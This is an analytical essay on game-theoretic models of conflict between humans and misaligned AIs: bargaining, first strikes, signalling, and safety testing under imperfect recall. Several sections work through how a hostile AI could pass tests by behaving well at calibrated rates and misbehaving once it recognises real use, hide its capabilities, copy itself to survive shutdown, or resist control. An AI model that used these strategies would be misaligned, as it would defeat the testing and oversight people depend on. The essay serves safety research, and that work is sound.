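Saklakov's formula represents humans only as a probability, while *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) models them as making a choice. The article concerns misaligned AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a fight. Salib and Goldstein put current systems below this level because people can reliably turn them off.

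In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and an AI each choose to attack or ignore the other. A human attack can be a shutdown, retraining or total control of the AI. An AI attack is anything that could stop people from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that both sides would aim for permanent victory, because an opponent who is only weakened may strike back.

People have a motive to attack because, under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, the owner would rather run one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The company keeps the gains from replacing the first system, while the harm from any retaliation could fall on everyone. Salib and Goldstein represent the result with these payoffs, the humans' first:

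| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides because it yields a payoff of 5000 instead of 3000 against an opponent who does not attack, and 1000 instead of 0 against one who does. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides attack and get 1000 each, although each would get 3000 if neither attacked.

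The payoffs reflect a few assumptions about war. The winner can use resources that the loser would have consumed. Attacks destroy some of those resources, and two attacks destroy more than one. Attacking is also better than being caught defending. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. That is true for whether attacking is the dominant strategy, but modest changes in the numbers can change the order.

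Suppose the AI needs people to run its power plants, and people need the AI to run much of their economy, so that a one-sided attack earns the attacker 2500 instead of 5000. Each side now does best to leave the other alone if it expects to be left alone. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, or assurance game, in which mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. Each side does best to keep the peace as long as it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below one third.

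Now suppose a one-sided attack still yields 5000, but war is so destructive that it leaves each side with −1000. A side that expects an attack does better to give in and get 0. This game is called Chicken. It has two equilibria in fixed choices, and in each of them one side attacks and the other yields. It also has a mixed equilibrium, where each side attacks with probability two thirds, so war occurs 44 percent of the time.

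The same conflict can therefore lead to a forecast of certain war, peace that depends on trust, or surrender by one side, depending on the game used to model it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the conflict could also be modeled as an assurance game or Chicken. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape, so it is a demanding test of their proposal to let AIs make contracts and own property. That difficulty is not evidence that people and AIs will actually face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

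A common objection is that the model assumes two unified players, one round and full information. Salib and Goldstein reasonably answer that copies of one AI system that share goals and can coordinate would act much like a single player, and that the first such system might draw investment away from rivals. Humanity is harder to treat as a single player, because a company that depends on an AI for revenue may delay a shutdown that the public would want, or carry out one that exposes everyone else to retaliation.

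Assuming a single round makes sense if an attack is final, though people and an AI would have dealt with each other many times before it. Full information is the least realistic of the three assumptions. Each side knows exactly what the other stands to gain, so neither side in the model attacks by mistake.

### Peace when the AI is indifferent

In Saklakov's two-player confrontation game, a theorem rules out a stable peace whenever the AI loses nothing by attacking. This is correct if the AI would gain by attacking a human who trusts it but, on a strict reading, wrong if the AI is exactly indifferent. An indifferent AI gains nothing by switching from cooperating to fighting, and a human gains nothing by preempting an AI that cooperates, so peace is still a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is fragile, and Saklakov may mean to exclude it with the word "stable". The exception applies only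 at a single value of the AI's incentive, so it makes little practical difference.

The prediction of conflict depends more on a payoff that Saklakov describes only as "low", which the AI gets if it fights a human who preempts. If the AI cooperates instead, it gets zero. If "low" is above zero, the AI fights, and the prediction holds. But fighting a losing battle could be worse for the AI than accepting a shutdown. In that case, if the AI would also gain by attacking a human who trusts it, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the human trusts the AI, the AI does better by attacking. If the AI is going to attack, the human does better by preempting. The AI then does better by submitting, and once it submits, the human does better by trusting it again. In the only equilibrium, the human preempts at random some of the time and the AI attacks at random some of the time, which is a much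 weaker prediction than inevitable conflict.

### Mutual fear of a first strike

Two sides that both prefer peace can still end up at war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied how a small initial chance of attack might grow through what he called a "multiplier" effect. One side might strike because it fears the other will. The other side knows this and so has more to fear, which gives the first side more to fear too. Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen to rational players who understood their situation, or whether it required a mistake.

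The Stag Hunt shows how AIs and human operators who would prefer peace could still attack each other out of fear. Imagine many pairs of AIs and operators who differ in how much risk they will accept. Suppose that 10 percent of the AIs would attack under any circumstances, and that this is enough to make the most nervous 20 percent of operators strike first. A peaceful AI that doesn't know which kind of operator it has then faces a 20 percent chance of being attacked first. If another 15 percent of the AIs would rather fight than accept that risk, a quarter of all AIs are dangerous, and more operators have reason to strike first. The process may stop there or continue until almost everyone attacks, depending on how many players are close to the most risk they will accept. It can run before anyone has attacked, because each player can work out the later steps in advance.

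Saklakov's formula contains a similar loop. He grants that an AI's incentive to attack could rise if it expected humans to preempt, since this would in effect raise *p*, but he keeps the incentive fixed. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 is certain to win but would lose 30 in payoff by fighting. Attacking is worth 69 to it. At a shutdown risk of 0.4 percent per step, cooperating is worth about 71.6, so it cooperates. If its operators try to prevent an attack by raising the risk to 0.5 percent, cooperating is worth only about 66.9, so it attacks.

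Salib and Goldstein describe how such a conflict might escalate. A company tries to shut down or reprogram a misaligned AI, and the AI resists. This alarms others, including governments, who try harder to stop it. Each response is reasonable given what the other side has just done. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less safe. For instance, an AI might store copies of itself elsewhere only to survive a shutdown, but its operators would have good reason to see this as preparation for an attack.

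Misjudgements about strength make the problem worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, so rivals may each believe they would win. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. They are writing about rival states, but people also have difficulty judging what an AI could do in a fight, and the AI might have the same difficulty judging what people could do.

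In a nuclear standoff, the threat of retaliation discourages a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much victory must be worth to justify striking first: (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the attacker's loss from launching the strike. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, victory must be worth about 12 when the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, and 102 when the chance is 50 percent. The paper contrasts this with a race between states to build a dominant AI, where the loser would have no means of retaliating.

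Retaliation is also a weak threat against an AI that expects its operators to delete it anyway. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties would not deter such a system because it already expects the worst that people can do to it. The deterrent is instead the chance that its attack will fail, combined with whatever it would lose by ending a peaceful arrangement. An AI that expects nothing from peace has little to lose by attacking, even if the attack will probably fail.

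Some precautions are therefore more provocative than others. A lower tolerance for suspicious behaviour makes shutdown more likely, which gives the AI a stronger reason to attack. Tighter limits on what the AI can reach, or backup controls that it can't disable, make an attack more likely to fail. In the example above, raising the shutdown risk to 0.5 percent was enough to make the AI attack. If the operators had also cut its chance of success from 100 to 90 percent, attacking would have been worth about 59 and cooperating still 66.9, so the AI would have cooperated. The operators would need to set those limits before raising the shutdown risk, since an AI that learned of both plans in advance could do best to attack before either took effect.

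## Why might humans and an AI fight when a deal would cost less?

In Salib and Goldstein's payoff table, each side can attack or ignore the other but cannot negotiate. Most opponents can bargain, and because war destroys things both sides want, some division of what they are fighting over should suit both better than war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to agree on such a division. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied Fearon's answers to AI systems about as powerful as humans in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025). He argues that people and AIs would find it unusually hard to reach a deal and keep it.

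### The room for a deal

Suppose humans and an AI both want resources worth 100, such as a group of power stations and data centres. If they fight, the winner takes everything. Humans have a 60 percent chance of winning, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, fighting is worth 60 − 10, or 50, to the humans and 40 − 10, or 30, to the AI. Any split that gives the humans between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war.

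Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If *p* is the humans' chance of winning, and *h* and *a* are the losses war would cause the humans and the AI, as fractions of the stake, the range for the humans' share runs from *p* − *h* to *p* + *a*. The range exists because war causes these losses, so a weaker side should get a smaller share rather than end up at war. Conflicting goals therefore cannot explain a war on their own. Something must also stop the two sides from agreeing on a split, or from trusting each other to keep to it.

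Some stakes are hard to split. An off-switch, for example, either works or doesn't. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the two sides could still hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a war would. In the example, a lottery is worth 60 to the humans and 40 to the AI, 10 more than each would get by fighting. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes a version in which both sides accept the result of a war simulator they trust. A lottery would suit even an AI that cares only about total control and has no use for half the resources. But the loser can refuse to hand over the prize, so Powell treats indivisible stakes as a problem of keeping promises.

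### Disagreement about strength

Suppose the humans think they have a 75 percent chance of winning, and the AI thinks it has a 55 percent chance. The humans demand at least 65 and the AI at least 45. These add up to 110, so no split satisfies both. The costs of war leave room for some overconfidence, and a deal remains possible as long as the two estimates add up to less than 120 percent.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree widely about their chances of winning a war. A score on an AI benchmark does not translate into a chance of winning, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. People who think of AIs as obedient tools may be almost certain that humans would win. He grants that both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds, but he expects AIs to analyse evidence differently from people.

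Fearon argues that two fully rational players with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of who would win, so if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. They could remove the disagreement by sharing what they know, unless one of them gains by hiding it or lying. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan had better intelligence and a plan of attack, but revealing the plan could have ruined it.

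Bluffing creates a similar problem. Suppose the AI is either weak, with a 40 percent chance of winning, or strong, with a 70 percent chance, and the humans can make only one offer. A weak AI will accept 30, but a strong one needs 60. Offering 60 guarantees peace and leaves the humans with 40. Offering 30 leaves them with 70 if the AI is weak, but leads to a war worth 20 to them if it is strong. The humans do better to offer 30 if they think the AI is less than 60 percent likely to be strong. A strong AI cannot get the higher offer by announcing its strength, because a weak one would say the same.

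Baliga and Sjöström (2024) report in *Causes of War* that when military strength is private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace in general, even if treaties are enforceable. If both sides know the odds of winning and are unsure only about how much the other minds fighting, a mediator can propose dividing what is in dispute in proportion to strength, and both will accept. Knowing what an AI could do in a fight is therefore more useful for preventing war than knowing how much it wants to avoid one.

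Even a good model of bargaining may not predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining one war to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the bluffing example, a forecaster who knows as little about the AI as the humans do can give only the odds of war.

### When the AI is growing stronger

In the first example, both sides agree that the humans have a 60 percent chance of winning. If both also know that this chance will fall to 25 percent before they divide the stake, the humans will attack. Fighting today would give them 50. If they wait, the AI will be able to get 65 by fighting, so the humans can expect at most 35 from a deal.

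Both sides could do better if the humans held off and the AI later gave them 55. The AI would then keep 45, compared with 30 from a war today. But once it is stronger, it has no reason to accept less than 65. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it.

In this example, the humans strike first because they are losing strength. They need not expect the AI ever to attack them. Fearon argues that a declining power attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. More information would not prevent the attack, since both sides already know the odds and each other's aims. Goldstein adds that the rising side may see the attack coming and strike first, although here the AI would gain nothing by doing so unless attacking first improved its odds.

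A human attack might look more like regulation than war. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans who can halt the transition to a more capable AI that no longer needs them. They halt it when they expect the later bargain to be worse for them than the present one. Both sides can end up worse off than they would with a binding promise from the AI.

The risk of war depends on how far and how fast power shifts. If the humans' chance of winning falls by more than 20 percentage points, which equals the two sides' combined losses from war, no later deal can match what they would get by fighting now. After a smaller fall, an acceptable deal is possible but not certain. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain wars over first-strike advantages and strategic territory. Goldstein expects such shifts because AI systems improve with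 more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may help build better successors. Gradual growth is less dangerous if the resources provide benefits over time, because the AI can compensate the humans for their lost strength with a larger share early on.

Some disputes are over things that affect future bargaining power. An AI would weaken its position in later bargaining by accepting an off-switch, and humans would weaken theirs by letting it improve itself. Fearon's historical example is Finland, which refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in 1939, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. The two countries went to war that year.

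### Limits on a war

Goldstein's third cause of war is a lack of *focal points*, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. He uses it mainly to explain why a war might escalate. In his example, each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. This is another Stag Hunt, and each side does best to limit the war if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

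Human enemies have used coastlines and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons as focal points. Focal points work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities to protect, biological weapons may not harm it, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

Fearon doubts that two players would fail to cooperate in a Stag Hunt if they could talk, and people and AIs can talk to each other. But talking may not be enough if either side might prefer total war whatever the other does. Baliga and Sjöström report that talking can reduce the fear of a first strike, but that in general only a binding treaty removes it.

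The prospect of total war also makes a deal easier to reach. If each side in the first example expected to lose 25 instead of 10, the bargaining range would widen to 35 to 85. The overconfident players would demand only 50 and 30, so they could agree. The humans facing a loss of strength would get 35 by fighting now and up to 50 by waiting. A lack of focal points could therefore make war more destructive but less likely to begin, provided both sides recognise the danger beforehand.

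### A war without an AI government

The bargaining model treats each side as a single player that can accept an offer. Goldstein describes how AIs might come to act together, first by striking against companies, then by pooling funds, protecting one another and collecting taxes. He also thinks they could fight without a government. AIs enslaved by existing states might start a civil war, and loosely coordinated systems could wage a guerrilla campaign. States with weak institutions would be especially vulnerable.

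He argues that the structure of the game matters more than how the AIs are organised. That is plausible as an explanation of why they would fight, but less so of whether they could make peace. If the AIs were organised as a guerrilla movement without leaders, nobody could accept 40 for all of them and stop the rest from fighting. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the same problem for a single model, since a deal with one running copy may not bind the others.

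Divisions among humans can also prevent a deal. Powell describes how shifts in power between factions within a country can lead to a war that would not happen if each country were unified.

### Would Goldstein's remedies work?

To reduce disagreement about strength, Goldstein proposes better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. He would also design AIs to analyse evidence as people do. In the example with overconfident players, a deal would become possible again if both sides concluded from tests that the humans had a 60 percent chance of winning. But tests could also reveal a coming shift in power, which might prompt the humans to attack. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI would have a reason to hide its abilities, whatever its aims. Mohseni shows that all highly capable AIs in his model hide their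 abilities if such AIs are not too common and lose little enough by hiding them.

Limiting the growth of AI capabilities would reduce the power shift itself. In the example, keeping the humans' chance of winning at 40 percent or more would allow a later deal that gives them 50, as much as they would get by fighting now. Such a limit is hard to enforce because each developer has a reason to exceed it if it expects its rivals to.

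Goldstein also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides have borders to respect. A published "price list" could match each human city to a computing cluster, to discourage attacks on either. But territory can make an AI stronger. Suppose the humans in the first example give it 40 to settle the dispute, and it uses this to raise its chance of winning from 40 to 75 percent. It can then reopen the dispute and demand at least 65 of the total. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders. They report that a series of short-term deals may avoid it if strength grows smoothly with wealth and the recipient can keep short-term promises. Small transfers would therefore be safer than creating an AI state all at once.

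Trade is more promising, at least while the AI needs what people supply, because it gives both sides more to lose from war, which widens the bargaining range. Property rights would make trade easier, but they could also let an AI build up the resources for an attack.

Goldstein proposes giving AIs democratic rights, because democracies rarely fight one another. That evidence comes from human states, and an AI with the right to vote might be able to win elections by copying itself. He also suggests building AIs with different designs to make it harder for them to coordinate. This could weaken an uprising, but it would also make it harder for anyone to negotiate on the AIs' behalf.

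### Could an AI bind itself?

The power-shift argument assumes that the AI cannot commit to a future division. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) suggests that advanced AIs may be able to make commitments that humans cannot. In the model, each of two AIs chooses a program to bargain for it and lets the other verify the choice. What a program demands can depend on its opponent's program. For example, it might demand everything from an opponent that is certain to give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Developers might make commitments possible by training a model to keep them and using interpretability tools to check its internal workings.

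An imperfect commitment can still prevent a war. Suppose the AI in the power-shift example promises the humans 60, and would give them 35 if it broke the promise. The humans do better to wait if they think the chance that it will keep its word is above 60 percent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes a similar point about rivals who fear what the United States would do with a decisive lead in AI. The United States would find it hard to make credible promises to rivals who were very confident that it would abuse its power, but such promises could help prevent war with rivals who were unsure.

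DiGiovanni models bargaining between AIs and assumes every commitment is fully credible. People bargaining with an AI would need tools they could trust to read its intentions correctly. The AI might also become capable enough to get around whatever bound it, so Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt its progress.

The ability to make firm commitments can also cause conflict. One of DiGiovanni's agents might lock in a demand for 50 percent while the other locks in a demand for 70 percent, and the two could then fight. Clifton warns of commitment races, in which each side hurries to commit first, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes strategies that would guarantee each player an outcome no worse than its least preferred trade.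 Agents that are transparent enough to each other would each have an incentive to adopt these strategies, but humans cannot make their minds transparent in the same way.

An AI also has reason to distrust human promises, because researchers often deceive AIs in tests. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes holding most of an AI's payment in escrow until people can judge whether it cooperated. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, in some cases offering a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objections to Fish, who leads model welfare work at Anthropic. The experiment is weak evidence that payment would persuade a more powerful AI to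 give up a chance to take control.

### When the AI is far stronger

Goldstein restricts his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power because a much stronger AI might lose almost nothing by fighting. He compares this to people stepping on ant-hills. Suppose 100 units of value are at stake, and an AI has a 99 percent chance of winning them all in a war but would lose 1 unit by fighting. It can expect to get 98 from war, so a peaceful deal is still possible, but only one that leaves humans at most 2.

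Mohseni analyses what humans could get from a peaceful deal with such an AI. If it doesn't care about them, it will leave them at most a share of resources equal to the fraction of its output that depends on their cooperation plus the fraction they could destroy in a conflict. If these fractions are 20 and 10 percent, humans can get at most 30 percent. If they needed 40 percent to maintain their standard of living, they would be worse off than before AI. Mohseni expects both fractions to shrink as AI becomes more capable.

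Mohseni attributes to Matthew Barnett the objection that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from humans. But an AI that wanted more land, energy or materials could make people poorer by outbidding them, without attacking them.

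## Can people tell a hostile AI from a friendly one by its behaviour?

People can watch how an AI handles smaller tasks before trusting it with something important. This trial period can tell hostile AIs from friendly ones only if the hostile ones behave worse during it, and a hostile AI that knows people are watching has good reason to behave well until they trust it.

### When both types behave well

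Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, describe a signalling game between a human and an AI that is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. The AI knows its own type and chooses whether to help people. The human sees that choice, but not the type, and either leaves the AI on or shuts it down. The human gets 1 for leaving a friendly AI on or shutting down a hostile one, and −1 for either mistake. The AI gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if it doesn't. A friendly AI also gets 1 for helping and loses 1 for not helping, while a hostile AI loses 1 for helping and gets 1 for not helping. The AI's total payoffs are:

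| | Human leaves it on | Human shuts it down |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly AI helps** | 11 | −9 |
| **Friendly AI doesn't help** | 9 | −11 |
| **Hostile AI helps** | 9 | −11 |
| **Hostile AI doesn't help** | 11 | −9 |

Suppose at first that a hostile AI acts on its preference and doesn't help. The human then does best to shut down every AI that doesn't help and leave the others on. Under that rule, a hostile AI gets −9 by not helping and 9 by helping, so it helps. Now every AI helps, and the human can't tell the hostile ones from the friendly ones by their behaviour. Half of the AIs are hostile, so leaving one on and shutting it down both give the human 0 on average, and the human has no reason to change the rule. The result is a Nash equilibrium in which the human never shuts the AI down.

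This is a *pooling equilibrium*. In a *separating equilibrium*, the types behave differently, so the human can tell them apart. In this game, helping lowers a hostile AI's payoff by 2 and avoiding shutdown raises it by 20, so the AI would reveal itself only if good behaviour lowered its payoff by more than 20. *AI Alignment as a Game*, a textbook chapter, warns that a capable AI may be able to appear friendly while giving up almost nothing.

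Pooling also requires people to trust an AI that behaves well. Suppose 80 percent of AIs are hostile instead of half. If they all helped, the human would do best to shut them all down, and a hostile AI would then gain nothing by helping. But if no hostile AI helped, the human would trust every AI that helped, and hostile AIs would want to help again. In equilibrium, a hostile AI helps a quarter of the time, and the human shuts down a helpful AI 90 percent of the time. Good behaviour is now informative, because an AI that helps has a 50 percent chance of being hostile, down from 80 percent. But the human gets this information only by shutting down nine in ten of the friendly AIs.

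### What people learn from good behaviour

People can use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of an AI's type. Let *q* again be the chance that an AI is hostile before anyone has watched it. If a hostile AI behaves well with probability *h* and a friendly one with probability *f*, then after one instance of good behaviour the chance that the AI is hostile is

*qh*/(*qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Suppose *q* is 20 percent and friendly AIs always behave well. If a careless hostile AI behaves well in only 90 percent of tasks, 30 good results in a row lower the chance that the AI is hostile to about 1 percent. But if a hostile AI also behaves well every time, *h* and *f* are both 1 and the formula gives *q* again, so the chance stays at 20 percent however many good results there are.

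Between these cases, a patient observer can learn something. *AI Alignment as a Game* includes a simulation in which a friendly AI behaves well in 90 percent of rounds and a deceptive one in 85 percent. After watching the deceptive AI for 30 rounds, an observer who started undecided is 35.5 percent confident that it is friendly. With the chapter's payoffs, trusting the AI is worthwhile only above 40 percent, so the observer has just enough evidence to withhold trust. At the average rate of evidence, it would take about 240 rounds for that confidence to fall to 5 percent. The observer must also know how often each type misbehaves, which nobody knows for real AI systems.

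### No warning before the break

A hostile AI that can imitate a friendly one perfectly should not appear to turn hostile gradually. An observer's estimate of the probability that it is hostile might stay at 20 percent for years and then jump to 100 percent when it attacks. Unlike militants who want concessions, an AI that people can switch off has no reason to reveal its hostility early. The timing of its attack would depend on what it gains by waiting.

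This prediction is difficult to test before an attack, because a friendly AI and a patient deceiver would both build up a long record of good behaviour. Sudden hostility would not prove that the AI had been deceiving people either, since it might have been friendly until retraining gave it new aims a week earlier.

The prediction also depends on how well the AI can deceive people. An AI that sometimes misjudges what people will notice would make small mistakes that investigators could use to catch it. If people see no warning signs, the AI is probably either friendly or very good at deceiving them.

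*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot, in general, distinguish an aligned AI from one that complies only under certain conditions. If the AI can recognize a test, harder tests may only make it misbehave solely in real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode.

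### Tests that look like real use

Volkswagen's cars could cheat on emissions tests only because they could detect them. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what happens when an AI can't tell a test from real use. In its *deceptive alignment game*, a tester gives an AI some number of simulated tasks and then decides whether to deploy it on a real one. The AI behaves well or badly in each task, but only the real one affects anyone's payoff.

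If the tester deploys the AI, the tester gets *G* if the AI behaves well in the real task and −1 if it behaves badly. A friendly AI has the same payoffs as the tester. A hostile AI gets *R* for behaving badly in the real task and −1 for behaving well. Everyone gets 0 if the tester doesn't deploy the AI, so a hostile AI does worse by behaving well in the real task than by not being deployed.

The AI knows the rules but remembers none of its earlier tasks, which game theorists call *imperfect recall*. Developers could create this condition by running many copies of the AI from the same starting point, or by resetting it after each task. Because every task looks the same to the AI, it has to behave well with the same probability *p* in all of them. A hostile AI will fail the tests if it always behaves badly, but if it always behaves well, it must also do so in real use, where it gets −1. It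 does best to behave well some of the time, since its bad behaviour may then come only after the tests.

Suppose the tester deploys the AI only if it behaves well in all *N* tests. A hostile AI passes with probability *p*^*N*. In real use it gets −1 with probability *p* and *R* with probability 1 − *p*, an average of *R* − (*R* + 1)*p*. It therefore chooses *p* to maximize

*p*^*N* × (*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*).

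Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). If *R* is 2, a hostile AI facing one test behaves well with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. With five tests, it behaves well on each with probability 5/6 × 2/3, or 5/9, so it passes all five only about 5.3 percent of the time. The last column below assumes that half of all AIs are hostile and that friendly ones always pass.

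| Tests | Hostile AI behaves well in each task | Hostile AI passes every test | Chance that an AI that passed is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 10 | 61% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 63% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

More tests make a hostile AI behave better, but its *p* stays below *R*/(*R* + 1), here two thirds, because above that level it would lose by being deployed. So with enough tests, the tester catches almost every hostile AI, which Chen and colleagues call the *screening* effect. The tests also have a *disciplining* effect, because a hostile AI that gets through still behaves well some of the time in real use.

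Which effect the tester should aim for depends on the payoffs. Deploying an AI known to be hostile is worth *Gp* − (1 − *p*) to the tester, which is positive if *p* is above 1/(*G* + 1). If *R* is at most 1/*G*, a hostile AI will never behave well often enough to be worth deploying, so the tester does best to screen out every hostile AI. With *R* at 2, this holds when *G* is one half or less. If *G* is exactly one half and half of all AIs are hostile, a tester who could read an AI's type would get 0.25 on average, while a tester who runs five tests gets about 0.246. Without tests, the tester would do best to deploy nothing and get 0.

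If *R* is greater than 1/*G*, the tester can do better by using hostile AIs than by rejecting them. If *G* is 2 and *R* is still 2, the tester gains from any AI that behaves well more than a third of the time, and a hostile AI will accept deployment if it has to behave well no more than two thirds of the time. The tester can run a large number of tests and deploy every AI that behaves well in at least just under two thirds of them. A hostile AI will behave well slightly more often than that and will almost always pass. Each hostile AI is then worth about 1 to the tester, because 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 = 1. If half of all AIs are hostile, the tester gets about 1.5 on average, compared with 1 from rejecting every hostile AI. This could suit a developer whose AI writes advertising copy, but it would hardly suit one whose AI runs a power grid, where a single bad act could outweigh any number of good ones.

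### When the tester cannot commit

The disciplining strategy works only if the tester can commit to it in advance. If a hostile AI narrowly missed the two-thirds mark, the tester would still gain by deploying it, since it behaves well often enough to be useful. An AI that expected the tester to deploy it anyway would have no reason to reach the mark. Chen and colleagues find that, without commitment, a hostile AI behaves well just often enough that deploying it is worth nothing to the tester. When *R* and *G* are both 2, a single test is enough to produce this outcome. The hostile AI behaves well a third of the time, and the tester gets 1 instead of 1.5.

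When *R* is at most 1/*G*, screening is more reliable because the tester has no reason to break the rule. An AI that fails even one test must be hostile, so the tester does not want to deploy it. An AI that passes many tests is probably friendly, and the tester does want to deploy it.

The situation is worse if the AI remembers its earlier tasks, because it can then count them. The tester could keep it from knowing which task is real by choosing the number of tests at random. For instance, the tester might pick any number from zero to nine with equal probability and deploy the AI if it behaves well in all of those tests. A hostile AI does best to behave badly in its first task, which is real only one time in ten, so the tester catches it 90 percent of the time. But this rule also requires the tester to deploy an AI without any tests one time in ten. A tester who is worried about hostile AIs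 would rather break the rule and run a test, and the AI can foresee this. Chen and colleagues prove that if the tester can't commit to such a rule, testing an AI with a full memory is no better than deciding on the basis of the original estimate *q* alone.

### Does a hostile AI mind behaving well?

The near-perfect screening in the table depends on the hostile AI's payoff of −1 for behaving well in real use. Kovařík and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the earlier paper, work through an example in which this payoff is 0. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times, and there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is hostile and wants to plant security flaws.

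If a hostile assistant always planted flaws in 1 percent of its programs, an assistant that passed every test would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being hostile. But a strategic hostile assistant that can't recognize tests plants flaws in only about 1 in 1,000 programs, so it passes every test 37 percent of the time and then plants an average of 10 flaws in real use. In that case, an assistant that has passed every test still has a 27 percent chance of being hostile.

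If a hostile AI loses nothing by behaving well, its chance of passing never falls below 37 percent, however many tests it faces. But it misbehaves less often as the number of tests grows. If it gains something from behaving well in real use, Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will make it behave well every time. A less hostile AI is therefore harder to catch but easier to keep well behaved, provided it never finds out when the tests are over.

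### When the AI recognizes real use

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that safety testing in simulated environments rests on the assumption that an AI can't tell them from the real world, but this assumption doesn't have to hold perfectly. Chen and colleagues prove that a tester who can commit to a rule and run enough tests will catch almost every hostile AI, as long as every clue the AI might see in real use also sometimes appears in tests. A hostile AI must misbehave after at least one clue to gain anything from deployment, and with enough tests that clue will appear in one of them.

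The result fails if some clue appears only in real use. Suppose a hostile AI with *R* at 2 has a 40 percent chance of being certain, once deployed, that its task is real. Otherwise it has no information, and it never gets any during tests. By Chen and colleagues' formula, it passes a single test 56 percent of the time, all of five tests 68 percent of the time, and all of nine or more tests every time. Extra tests now make hostile AIs less likely to fail, because the AI can behave well whenever it is unsure and wait for a task that it knows is real. A large number of tests still screens out hostile AIs if their chance of recognizing real use is below 1/(*R* + 1), or one third in this example, but can't distinguish them from friendly ones if the chance is higher.

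The AI's motive matters as well as its perception, because the more it gains by an attack, the higher *R* is and the lower the critical chance. If an attack were worth 99 times what the AI would lose by behaving well in real use, a 1 percent chance of recognizing a real opportunity would be enough to defeat this kind of testing. The method is therefore least reliable in high-stakes deployments, where a realistic test is probably also hardest to build.

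Testers also have to notice bad behaviour when it occurs. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option to their example, in which a hostile AI pursues its own aims in a way that testers can't distinguish from good behaviour. The AI then never has a reason to behave well, and no number of tests will stop it. Testers can check a mathematical proof, but they would struggle to check a plan that takes years to play out, or to simulate one convincingly. According to Chen and colleagues, a hostile AI would also have less reason to behave well if it knew that a successor with similar aims would get a chance after it failed.

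### Lie detectors

Besides watching an AI's behaviour, people could examine its internal workings or read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. These methods act as lie detectors that sometimes miss a lie and sometimes give a false alarm. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector of this kind to a signalling game.

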